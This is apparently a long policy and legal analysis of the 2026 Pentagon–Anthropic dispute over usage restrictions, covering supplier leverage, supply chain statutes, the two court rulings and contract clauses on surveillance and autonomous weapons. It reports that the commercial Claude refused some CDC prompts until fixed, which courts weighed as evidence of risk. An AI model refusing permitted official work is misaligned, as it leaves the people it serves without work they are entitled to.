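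Hegseth had allowed six months for the whole change. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael as saying that the work on Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses to analyze intelligence, had moved "months ago". The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) noted that this was more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

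Replacing the only supplier took about seven months, in wartime and on the direct orders of the defense secretary. That is fast for a large bureaucracy and very short compared with the life of a mine. The earlier numbers illustrate how little protection such a short delay gives a lab. Suppose again that G = 60 and d = 0.9, and that V is 10 a year until the state has installed a replacement and 2 a year afterwards. If the replacement takes one year, the state loses about 25 by breaching. For the loss to exceed 60, the lab would have to remain irreplaceable for nine years.

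It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon gave up any quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong incentive to say so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which could not run agents or read email, so the difference may not reflect Claude's quality. A different model on the same platform might have been just as slow.

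The gain from switching also depends on what the new supplier permits. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it later amended its agreement, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). If the new supplier has the same restrictions, the state bears the burden of switching and still doesn't get the use that the first supplier prohibited.

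The state does not always act as one either. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic. The Pentagon may gain from a breach while other agencies lose access to a model they want. If the Pentagon makes the decision and ignores those losses, V is smaller than it would be for the government as a whole.

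### What Anthropic stood to lose

The July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. News reports usually gave this figure for what was at stake, but it is far too small.

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a March 2026 court declaration in which Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that "hundreds of millions of dollars" of 2026 revenue from work for the Pentagon alone was at risk. That is more than the agreement would have brought in, presumably because the Pentagon also used Claude through other contractors. Rao's estimate of "multiple billions" for the whole business allowed for some customers reading the government's ban more broadly than others.

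The ban affected customers who had nothing to do with Anthropic's military work. Capital Brief reported that some defense technology firms dropped Claude. At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer said that more than 100 business customers had expressed doubts about continuing and that a financial services company had paused talks on a $50 million contract, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The lawyer also asked the government to promise no further retaliation before the next hearing, but the Justice Department's lawyer declined, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Without that promise, Anthropic couldn't put an upper limit on its losses.

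These are forecasts of revenue, not profit, and Anthropic made them before a court blocked the measures, so they don't show what the company actually lost. But even a small chance of such a loss would have outweighed the contract. For example, if Anthropic had put the chance of a $2 billion loss at one in ten, the expected loss would have been $200 million, twice the most the agreement could bring in per year on average.

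In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called the same harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court was weighing it against the needs of a military at war. A lab deciding whether to give up a red line would compare the loss with its own revenue, and the loss could be large enough to decide the matter. Anthropic's October prospectus still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan reported.

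Considering the contract alone, the Pentagon probably depended more on Anthropic in February 2026 than Anthropic did on the Pentagon. The Pentagon's classified work relied on one model, Anthropic's, while Anthropic had a modest contract that it was willing to lose. But Anthropic had much more to lose if the government's other powers are counted. By October, the Pentagon no longer depended on Anthropic even for classified work.

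### When the government is locked in

A supplier can also hold up a government that relies on it alone, and the same reasoning shows when the government should worry. Suppose losing a model overnight would cost a military 60, because it would have to improvise in the middle of an operation, while an orderly replacement would cost only 10. A lab that threatened to withdraw at once could then extract almost 50 in exchange for staying through the handover. It would lose the military's future business, worth, say, 5 a year in profit. At d = 0.9 that business is worth 45, so the lab would gain from making the threat.

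If the military has a second model ready, so that suddenly losing the first would do only 20 in damage, the lab could extract at most 10. The threat is then no longer worth making, even if the lab cares only about money.

Besides a higher price, the lab could demand new restrictions or the right to approve particular operations, which was the Pentagon's stated fear. A lab that left in the middle of a war because it sincerely objected to it could do just as much damage as a greedy one. The Pentagon couldn't verify that Anthropic would never do this, and a military planner would be negligent to rely on the good character of a company's current management.

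However, a government has defenses that an ordinary customer lacks. It can threaten to compel supply, as Hegseth did, and it can punish the supplier by harming its other business. A lab that abandoned a military during an operation would also frighten its other large customers. Given those losses, the lab in the example would probably keep its word. Anthropic's offers to help with the transition are consistent with this, although they don't prove what it would have done in a worse dispute.

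Other companies can also add to lock-in. Thomas and Worrall describe how Mexican firms came to depend on the foreign carmakers and lobbied for them, which strengthened the carmakers' position against the state. Contractors that build their products on one lab's model could lobby for that lab in the same way, but in 2026 they mostly did not. Several technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but defense contractors had their own military sales to protect, and the ban made Claude a liability for them.

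A government that foresees this has a reason to insist on "all lawful uses" before it depends on a model, just as a lab has a reason to underinvest. The demand may then be a precaution against hold-up, even if the lab sees the demand itself as hold-up. Buying from several labs is a more direct precaution, and it also deals with problems that no usage clause can solve, such as Michael's example of a sole supplier whose model falls behind its rivals.

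Having several suppliers weakens each lab's leverage over the government, but it may also weaken the government's over each lab. If four labs share the work, each earns less from it and so loses less revenue by refusing a new demand. This helps a lab keep a red line only if the government doesn't extend the punishment to the lab's other customers and the other three labs don't take the work.

### What an assessor should collect

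Most of these quantities are uncertain, but even a rough range is better than the headline value of the contract.

| Quantity | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| The government's gain from the forbidden use (G) | List the missions that the red line blocks, and check whether other software or another lab's model could do them |
| The lab's advantage over the next-best supplier (V) | Compare models on the government's own tasks, and count only rivals that would accept the use |
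| Time to replace the model | Count the systems that contain it, including contractors' systems, and find out which rivals already have clearance for the same networks |
| Cost of losing the model overnight | Ask operators what they would do the next morning, and whether they have practiced it |
| Weight on the future (d) | Look at how long the deciding officials expect to stay, and when the next large purchase is due |
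| The lab's sunk investment | Add up the staff, facilities and software that no other customer would pay for |
| The lab's wider exposure | Estimate the revenue from other agencies, from contractors and from customers who would avoid a blacklisted supplier, then multiply by the chance that the government acts and the courts allow it |
| Willingness to leave, and to stay away | Check whether the lab has walked away from revenue before, and how soon it came back |

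An assessor should redo the estimate whenever a contract comes up for renewal or a rival gains access to the same networks. An estimate from February 2026 would have been badly out of date by October.

G is the hardest to estimate. Much of the evidence is classified, and a government in a dispute has reason to exaggerate how much a restriction harms it. Michael's complaint that he couldn't predict every use over the next 20 years also suggests that much of G is the value of never having to ask a supplier for permission, which a list of current missions would not show.

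## What a government can do beyond ending the contract, and what US courts have allowed

The table lists the main powers the US government can use against an AI lab beyond ending its contract. Between February 24 and March 4, 2026, the Trump administration threatened or used all of them except the one over patents.

| Power | Trigger | Procedure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation as a supply chain risk (10 U.S.C. 3252) | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | The defense secretary consults officials, finds in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notifies Congress | Covers only national security systems and equipment for them |
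| Exclusion from an agency's supply chain (41 U.S.C. 4713) | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology | The agency head makes a similar written finding and hears the supplier first, or afterwards if the matter is urgent | Covers only work for that agency, including work by its contractors |
| Compelled supply (Defense Production Act, 50 U.S.C. 4511) | The president considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defense | An agency places a priority order, which the company may reject only on listed grounds | Probably does not oblige a company to make a product it does not sell, though this is disputed |
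| Use of patented inventions (28 U.S.C. 1498) | The government or its contractor wants to use an invention without a license | None in advance | The government must pay, and gets no access to trade secrets |
| Presidential order to all agencies | None in statute | None in statute | The Constitution's protections of free speech and due process |
| Pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the company | No statute authorizes a general boycott | None | A court can set the order aside, but informal pressure is hard to prove |

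### The two supply chain laws

Congress passed what is now section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that enemies could reach US military systems through the global electronics industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions, quoted in the August ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of systems used for purposes such as intelligence or commanding forces. It also covers equipment that a contractor needs for such work, but not equipment the contractor buys incidentally, so it would not apply to a missile maker's accountants using Claude.

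Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly than section 3252. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 refers instead to "any person", and its list of dangers includes extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate". The 2018 Act also has a separate procedure for exclusion orders that cover many agencies, but neither of Anthropic's lawsuits concerned such an order.

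A supplier has to challenge the two measures in different courts. It can take a section 3252 designation to an ordinary federal trial court. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review an exclusion under section 4713, and the supplier has 60 days to request it. Hegseth used both laws on March 3, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9.

### Compelled supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept a contract and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. An agency marks the order as "rated", and the company usually has 10 or 15 working days to accept it or give a permitted reason for refusing. The Pentagon routinely places rated orders for ordinary military goods. A company that willfully refuses risks a small fine and up to a year's imprisonment for those responsible, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.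 Congress grants these powers for limited periods, so a lab assessing the threat should first check that they are in force.

The government has used the Defense Production Act to make companies deal with a customer they would rather avoid. During the 2001 California energy crisis, it ordered natural gas suppliers to keep selling to a utility they feared could not pay. But the suppliers only had to deliver a product they already sold.

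Hegseth raised the Act with Anthropic on February 24 but then designated the company instead, so neither court had to decide whether he could have used the Act to remove Claude's restrictions. The answer probably depends on whether the restrictions are in the contract or in the model.

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could have placed a rated order for the same model without those bans. It could argue that the power to compel supply would mean little if suppliers could attach their own conditions. Anthropic could reply that the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order when the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and that it had never supplied the Pentagon without the two bans. The government would probably answer that this exception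 covers commercial terms, such as price and delivery, and that Anthropic regularly changed its usage policy for government customers. The government seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because it would be asking for a model that Anthropic already makes.

The government's case is weaker when a lab has trained the restrictions into the model. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of values. Removing that training would mean making a different model. The Commerce Department's rules also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could respond that manufacturers often adapt products for the military, and that Anthropic had already made Claude Gov, which was less likely than the commercial model to refuse government work.

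A lab could also argue that an order to train a model on values the lab rejects is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. US courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but they have not settled how far that protection extends to training a model. The government would say it was buying a tool for its own use and nobody would mistake the model's output for the lab's opinion.

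Even if the government won, it would need the lab's engineers to retrain the model and keep it up to date, and they could resign. The Act is therefore probably more useful as a threat than as a way to get a good model.

### Using an invention without permission

A patent owner can usually ask a court to stop an infringer. But under section 1498, if the infringer is the US government or a contractor acting with its consent, the owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in a special court. The government doesn't have to declare an emergency or ask for a license first.

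This power can improve the government's bargaining position even if the government never uses it. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, threatened to buy generic versions of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer roughly halved the price it charged the government.

The threat would work less well against a frontier lab because the Pentagon wants the trained model, whose details labs keep secret, and a right to use patented inventions does not entitle the government to those details. The rule might matter more for a copy the government already holds. Section 1498 treats copyright similarly, so if courts regarded a model as a copyrighted work, which is uncertain, the lab could claim money for unauthorized use but could not stop it.

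### Orders to agencies and contractors

President Trump's order of February 27 did not rely on either supply chain law, and agencies obeyed it almost at once. That day, the government's purchasing agency suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

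Anthropic argued that the president had no authority to issue such an order. Judge Rita Lin rejected that claim, finding that Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending did not support it. But she ruled against the Pentagon and eight other agencies for carrying out the order, because it was retaliatory and Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. That part of the ruling did not cover five more agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision. A later president might therefore be able to issue a similar order with a neutral reason and a fair procedure.

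Hegseth's order to contractors went further and forbade "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government conceded in court that no statute authorized this. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, but she noted that he had never withdrawn the order and that several law firms had warned their clients about it. The Pentagon could also enforce the order informally, by quietly giving its next contract to another contractor.

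Lin cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. The Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure a group's business partners in order to punish or suppress its speech. A company can use this precedent when an official posts the threat on social media, as Hegseth did, but a threat made in a private phone call to a contractor would be much harder to prove.

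The government can also use export controls to pressure a lab. When it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June, the company shut off access to both. Masnick wrote on the technology site Techdirt that a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) triggered the order, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported the jailbreak. If so, the order had a cause separate from the Pentagon dispute. But the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a lab that suspected retaliation would have fewer ways to challenge an order.

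### The two rulings

Lin ruled on August 27 and the D.C. Circuit on September 25.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition of a risk? | No, because it insisted on its terms openly and nothing suggested sabotage | Yes, because "manipulate" does not require a bad motive |
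| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth asserted that none would do, with no sign that anyone had considered them | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
| Notice | The government had to hear Anthropic first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Cause of the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the government, 2–1 |

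The D.C. Circuit's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The wording explains much of the difference between the rulings, but not why the courts disagreed about less intrusive measures, since both laws require nearly the same written finding. Lin looked for evidence that someone had weighed the alternatives and found only boilerplate. The majority accepted that Hegseth could avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

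The courts also treated procedural mistakes differently. Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Under the Pentagon's rules for section 3252, the assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin would not excuse such errors, because she could not be sure that a proper process would have led to the same decision.

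In the other case, the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on March 19, considered the company's reply, and on June 3 refused to reverse its decision. The majority held that any earlier failure to give notice was harmless, since the Pentagon had by then considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them. Under this approach, a government can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections later, as long as it can point to an urgent need.

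Lin found no such urgency. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to notify Hesai and share the government's unclassified evidence before applying the label, unless it could show a specific need for haste. Anthropic's exclusion came during a war, which may have made haste easier to justify.

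### What counts as manipulation

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" more broadly than its ordinary sense of tampering with a product. On their reading, a company manipulates a product if it shapes the product's design or operation to "deny" the user some function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it fits this definition even if it acts "with noble intentions", as Katsas put it.

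Anthropic replied that it could not switch off a model the Pentagon had installed. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not rely on models "trapped in amber". Lin had considered the same point and found it unpersuasive, because the Pentagon tests every new version and decides whether to install it. Testing would probably catch a model that refused common military tasks, but it would be less reliable for rare situations the testers had not imagined.

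The majority also relied on Claude's record of refusing government requests. Lin's ruling describes a 2025 case in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic arranged a fix. Lin thought the customer was using the wrong version of the product, but the majority treated a few refusals as evidence that restrictions could block official work. For the majority, the refusals also made it easier to believe in the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down during an operation, a phrase that appears in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

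Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment.

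Both readings of the text are plausible. The word "maliciously" applies to only one item in the list, which suggests that Congress did not mean to require a bad motive for the others. Congress also replaced "adversary" with "any person". In Henderson's favor, "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts, so a reader would expect it to mean another hostile act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

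The stronger objection to the majority is that its reading may cover every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the May hearing, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" in support of the government's position (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If all such models qualify, the law does little to limit which lab the secretary excludes, and the choice may depend on whether a lab will accept "all lawful uses."

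Anthropic's two bans existed only in the contract, so the bans themselves could not have made Claude stop working. The majority could still reasonably answer that a lab's position in negotiations is evidence of how its models will behave. A lab that has promised to support every lawful use has a reason to fix an unwanted refusal, while one that objects to the use may leave it in place.

### Why the courts disagreed about the cause

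Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public statements about AI safety, but they disagreed about whether those statements led the government to act. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. The panel had leaned this way since April, when an order by all three judges, including Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

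The courts differed partly because they were judging different actions. Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and politics, and a boycott that went well beyond what was needed to protect military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion, which is easier to explain as a response to a supplier that would not agree to terms.

The majority and Lin also defined the protected speech differently. The majority asked whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for supporting regulation. Lin included everything Anthropic had told the Pentagon and the public about its red lines and the reasons for them. Under her definition, the speech and the refusal are closely connected, so evidence of anger about one is often evidence of anger about the other.

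Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had the burden of proving that it would have done the same thing without that motive. The government pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years, and that it acted against the company only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin replied that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without causing alarm, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. If the refusal and the publicity together led the government to act, both observations are correct, and the government is likely to lose because it has the burden of proof.

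The differences between the cases do not fully explain the conflicting rulings, because both the designation and the exclusion rested on Michael's memorandum. In it, Michael objected to Anthropic's contract terms, but also wrote that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin treated the remark about the press as direct evidence of retaliation, but a court that thought the contract terms were enough to justify exclusion could regard it as incidental.

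Courts usually give the government more leeway when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates the public. They balance a contractor's right to speak against the government's practical needs. Lin decided that this balancing test did not apply to a boycott, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. She also asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

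The First Amendment therefore gives a lab little protection for merely refusing a contract term. Speaking publicly about the refusal may give the lab a constitutional claim, but it can also anger officials. A lab that refuses silently would have to rely mostly on the wording of the two supply chain laws, and the broader one currently favors the government.

### What the government may do now

The government may stop buying from a lab. For now, the Pentagon may also use section 4713 to exclude the lab from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon may not order contractors to end unrelated business with the lab, and other agencies may not cut the lab off in retaliation for its speech. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on those wider measures, and other judges do not have to follow Lin's ruling because it is a trial court's decision.

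A lawful exclusion can still produce some of the effects of a boycott. A contractor that uses Claude throughout its business has to separate its Pentagon work from everything else and may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The trade association CCIA criticized the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors more uncertain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its members also include government contractors, which would bear that uncertainty.

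The rulings therefore protect a lab's other business better than they protect its red line. A lab that wants to keep military customers in the United States still has to negotiate under threat of exclusion.

### The months before judgment

Anthropic got its first relief quickly for a lawsuit. The wider measures took effect on February 27, and Lin blocked them four weeks later, on March 26. By then, one partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some had to rebuild products that contained Claude.

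The section 4713 exclusion stayed in force throughout. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend it until the case was decided, and the court refused on April 8. According to Clearinghouse, the judges were reluctant to undertake "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on May 19.

The court's ruling still came too late to preserve Anthropic's position. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed about three weeks earlier, in early September. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would already have moved most of its classified work to other suppliers, and the court could not have ordered it to move the work back.

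It is hard to say how much the delay cost. Defense News reported that by September Anthropic was claiming billions of dollars in lost business. The government had argued in Lin's court that the company's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. Still, the growth suggests that a lab with strong commercial demand can survive a long exclusion from military work if a court blocks the wider measures early. A smaller lab, or one with a less sympathetic judge, might have had to give in before any ruling.

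Both rulings could still change. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the federal appeals court for the western states on April 2, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. As of November 20, the D.C. Circuit had not decided Anthropic's October 13 petition for a rehearing. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if it granted a rehearing, the Pentagon could keep Claude out until the full court suspended the exclusion or struck it down.

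## Writing a restriction into a government contract

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in early 2026 that they would not let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans, but they wrote that limit into their contracts in very different ways.

US agencies can buy data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Phone apps and advertisers record where people go and what they read, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before taking a long record of a phone's location from the phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data sold on the open market. If a Pentagon office bought a year of location and travel records covering everyone in a US city, would the contract stop it from asking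 a model to find people who fit some pattern?

### Four clauses and one test

Anthropic's clause was a flat prohibition, which forbids a named use even if the law allows it. In the ordinary sense of the words, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans covers searching through a whole city's movements. The weak point is the word "mass". *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in US law and that the contract's definition, if it has one, is not public. The Pentagon could argue that surveillance of one city is not "mass" surveillance, or that sorting data it already owns is not surveillance. Courts sometimes interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and a usage policy is drafted by the lab.

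The negotiations suggest that both sides thought the ban covered purchased data. Citing public and private sources, thezvi reports that late in the talks Anthropic offered to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as long as it did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. By then the Pentagon was willing to compromise on other wording but insisted on that analysis. It would have had little reason to insist if it thought the existing ban allowed it.

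Small qualifiers also caused disagreement. In the clause on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw that phrase as a loophole. The Pentagon might decide, for example, that an override was inappropriate because an enemy could use it, and would then have no obligation to keep one.

OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on Wednesday, February 25 and signed that Friday, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and must follow listed laws, including the Fourth Amendment and FISA, when it handles private information. The contract also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information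 as consistent with these authorities".

This wording would probably allow the search. The government considers buying the data lawful, so the purchase would count as a lawful purpose. The Pentagon could argue that records on open sale are not private information, and that its internal rules keep the monitoring from being "unconstrained". OpenAI replied to such worries by saying that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and never planned to do it. But if the Pentagon uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for things that are already illegal, that assurance doesn't cover a purchase it considers legal.

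The weapons clause has the same structure. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause leaves the Pentagon about as free as it was before. A company normally can't do much about a customer's unlawful conduct, but if the contract repeats the law, unlawful use also breaches the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate.

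On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording that bars anyone from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

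On an ordinary reading, the new wording forbids the search and restricts more than the law does. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thought it was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith. He then described how a hostile Pentagon lawyer might get around it. FISA gives "surveillance" a technical meaning that centers on intercepting communications, so analyzing purchased records would fall outside it. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest watching someone over time, so a single query about who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York might not count as either.

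His first argument, that "surveillance" means only interception, is the weaker of the two. On that reading, the words about commercially acquired information would have almost no effect, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The argument about single queries is harder to answer. A lab could address it by forbidding the operation itself, for instance by barring use of the model to "search, combine or draw inferences from purchased records about people in the United States". Such a clause would also prohibit harmless work, such as checking a supplier's address, so the parties would need to write exceptions, which they could also dispute.

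Much less is public about Google and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They include the July 2025 agreements with all four labs and some later amendments. OpenAI's February 27 amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. None of the released xAI or Google documents has such a section, but this doesn't show that those companies accepted weaker terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, where one would expect to find one.

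The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reported that the Pentagon's May announcement of its classified-network deals described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". The outlet presumed that the companies, which included Google and SpaceX, had accepted OpenAI's terms. If "lawful operational use" is the only limit, the search is allowed.

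| Clause | Would it stop the search of purchased data? | The Pentagon's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans | Probably | One city, or data already on sale, is not "mass surveillance" |
| OpenAI, February 27: all lawful purposes, with a list of laws | Probably not | The purchase is lawful |
| OpenAI, March 2: no deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with purchased data | Probably, though single queries are doubtful | A one-off query does not track or monitor anyone |
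| Google and xAI: "lawful operational use", with any other terms unknown | Not on those words alone | The purchase is lawful |

Two of the documents that The Intercept obtained show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. OpenAI also said that its signed agreement reflects all its public red lines. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because of the redactions.

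The permission at the start of the contract can also affect what a lab may enforce by technical means. Thezvi reports that people on both sides of the Anthropic talks believed a lab that agreed to "all lawful use" could not then build a system to refuse lawful requests. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over the safety systems that run with its cloud-based model. The published excerpts do not include the wording that gives it this discretion, so it is hard to say which clause would take precedence if the two conflicted.

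### Freezing the law at signing

If a contract permits any lawful use, what it permits changes when the law does. Congress could widen surveillance powers, the president could amend Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, and the defense secretary could rewrite Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the Pentagon would still have to meet today's standards if the rules were loosened, because its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today".

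In the resource industries, OpenAI's provision would be called a stabilization clause, a contract term that shields an investor from later changes in the host state's law. OpenAI's version is unusual because it is meant to keep existing restrictions on the government rather than to protect the company from new burdens.

The published text supports OpenAI's reading only in part. It cites the version of Directive 3000.09 dated January 25, 2023, which is some evidence that the parties meant that version. It cites the executive order without a date, and the years in the citations of the two surveillance statutes are part of their names. "Applicable law" usually means the law that applies when someone acts. Thezvi writes that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation, though he could see a case for it as applied to the directive. The unpublished parts of the agreement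 might have stronger wording. To remove the doubt, the parties could attach the current texts to the contract and state that later amendments do not widen the permitted uses.

If an agency may lawfully buy and analyze records on the day a contract is signed, freezing the law as of that day preserves that permission, even if the freeze works perfectly. The February contract therefore needed a new restriction to cover purchased data, which is why the March 2 wording matters more than the claim about future changes in law.

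Resource contracts contain several kinds of stabilization clause. A freezing clause exempts the project from laws passed after signing. An intangibility clause bars the state from changing the contract without the company's consent. An economic equilibrium clause lets the state change the law but requires it to restore the company's financial position, for example by lowering a royalty or extending the contract. Andrea Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008), a study for the International Finance Corporation and the United Nations, found that investors got much broader protection from poorer countries than from rich ones. Some of the broadest clauses covered new environmental and labor laws as well as taxes.

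Companies have used these clauses more successfully to win compensation than to preserve the original deal. Libya promised two US oil companies, Texaco and a subsidiary of Standard Oil of California, that it would not alter their rights without their consent, then nationalized their concessions in 1973 and 1974. An arbitrator ruled in 1977 that the promise bound Libya and ordered it to give the concessions back. Libya instead settled by giving the companies about $152 million of crude oil. When Kuwait nationalized the concession of another US company, Aminoil, the arbitrators awarded compensation but held that the stabilization clause did not forbid nationalization. They would not assume that a state had given up such a power for 60 years without an express term in the contract.

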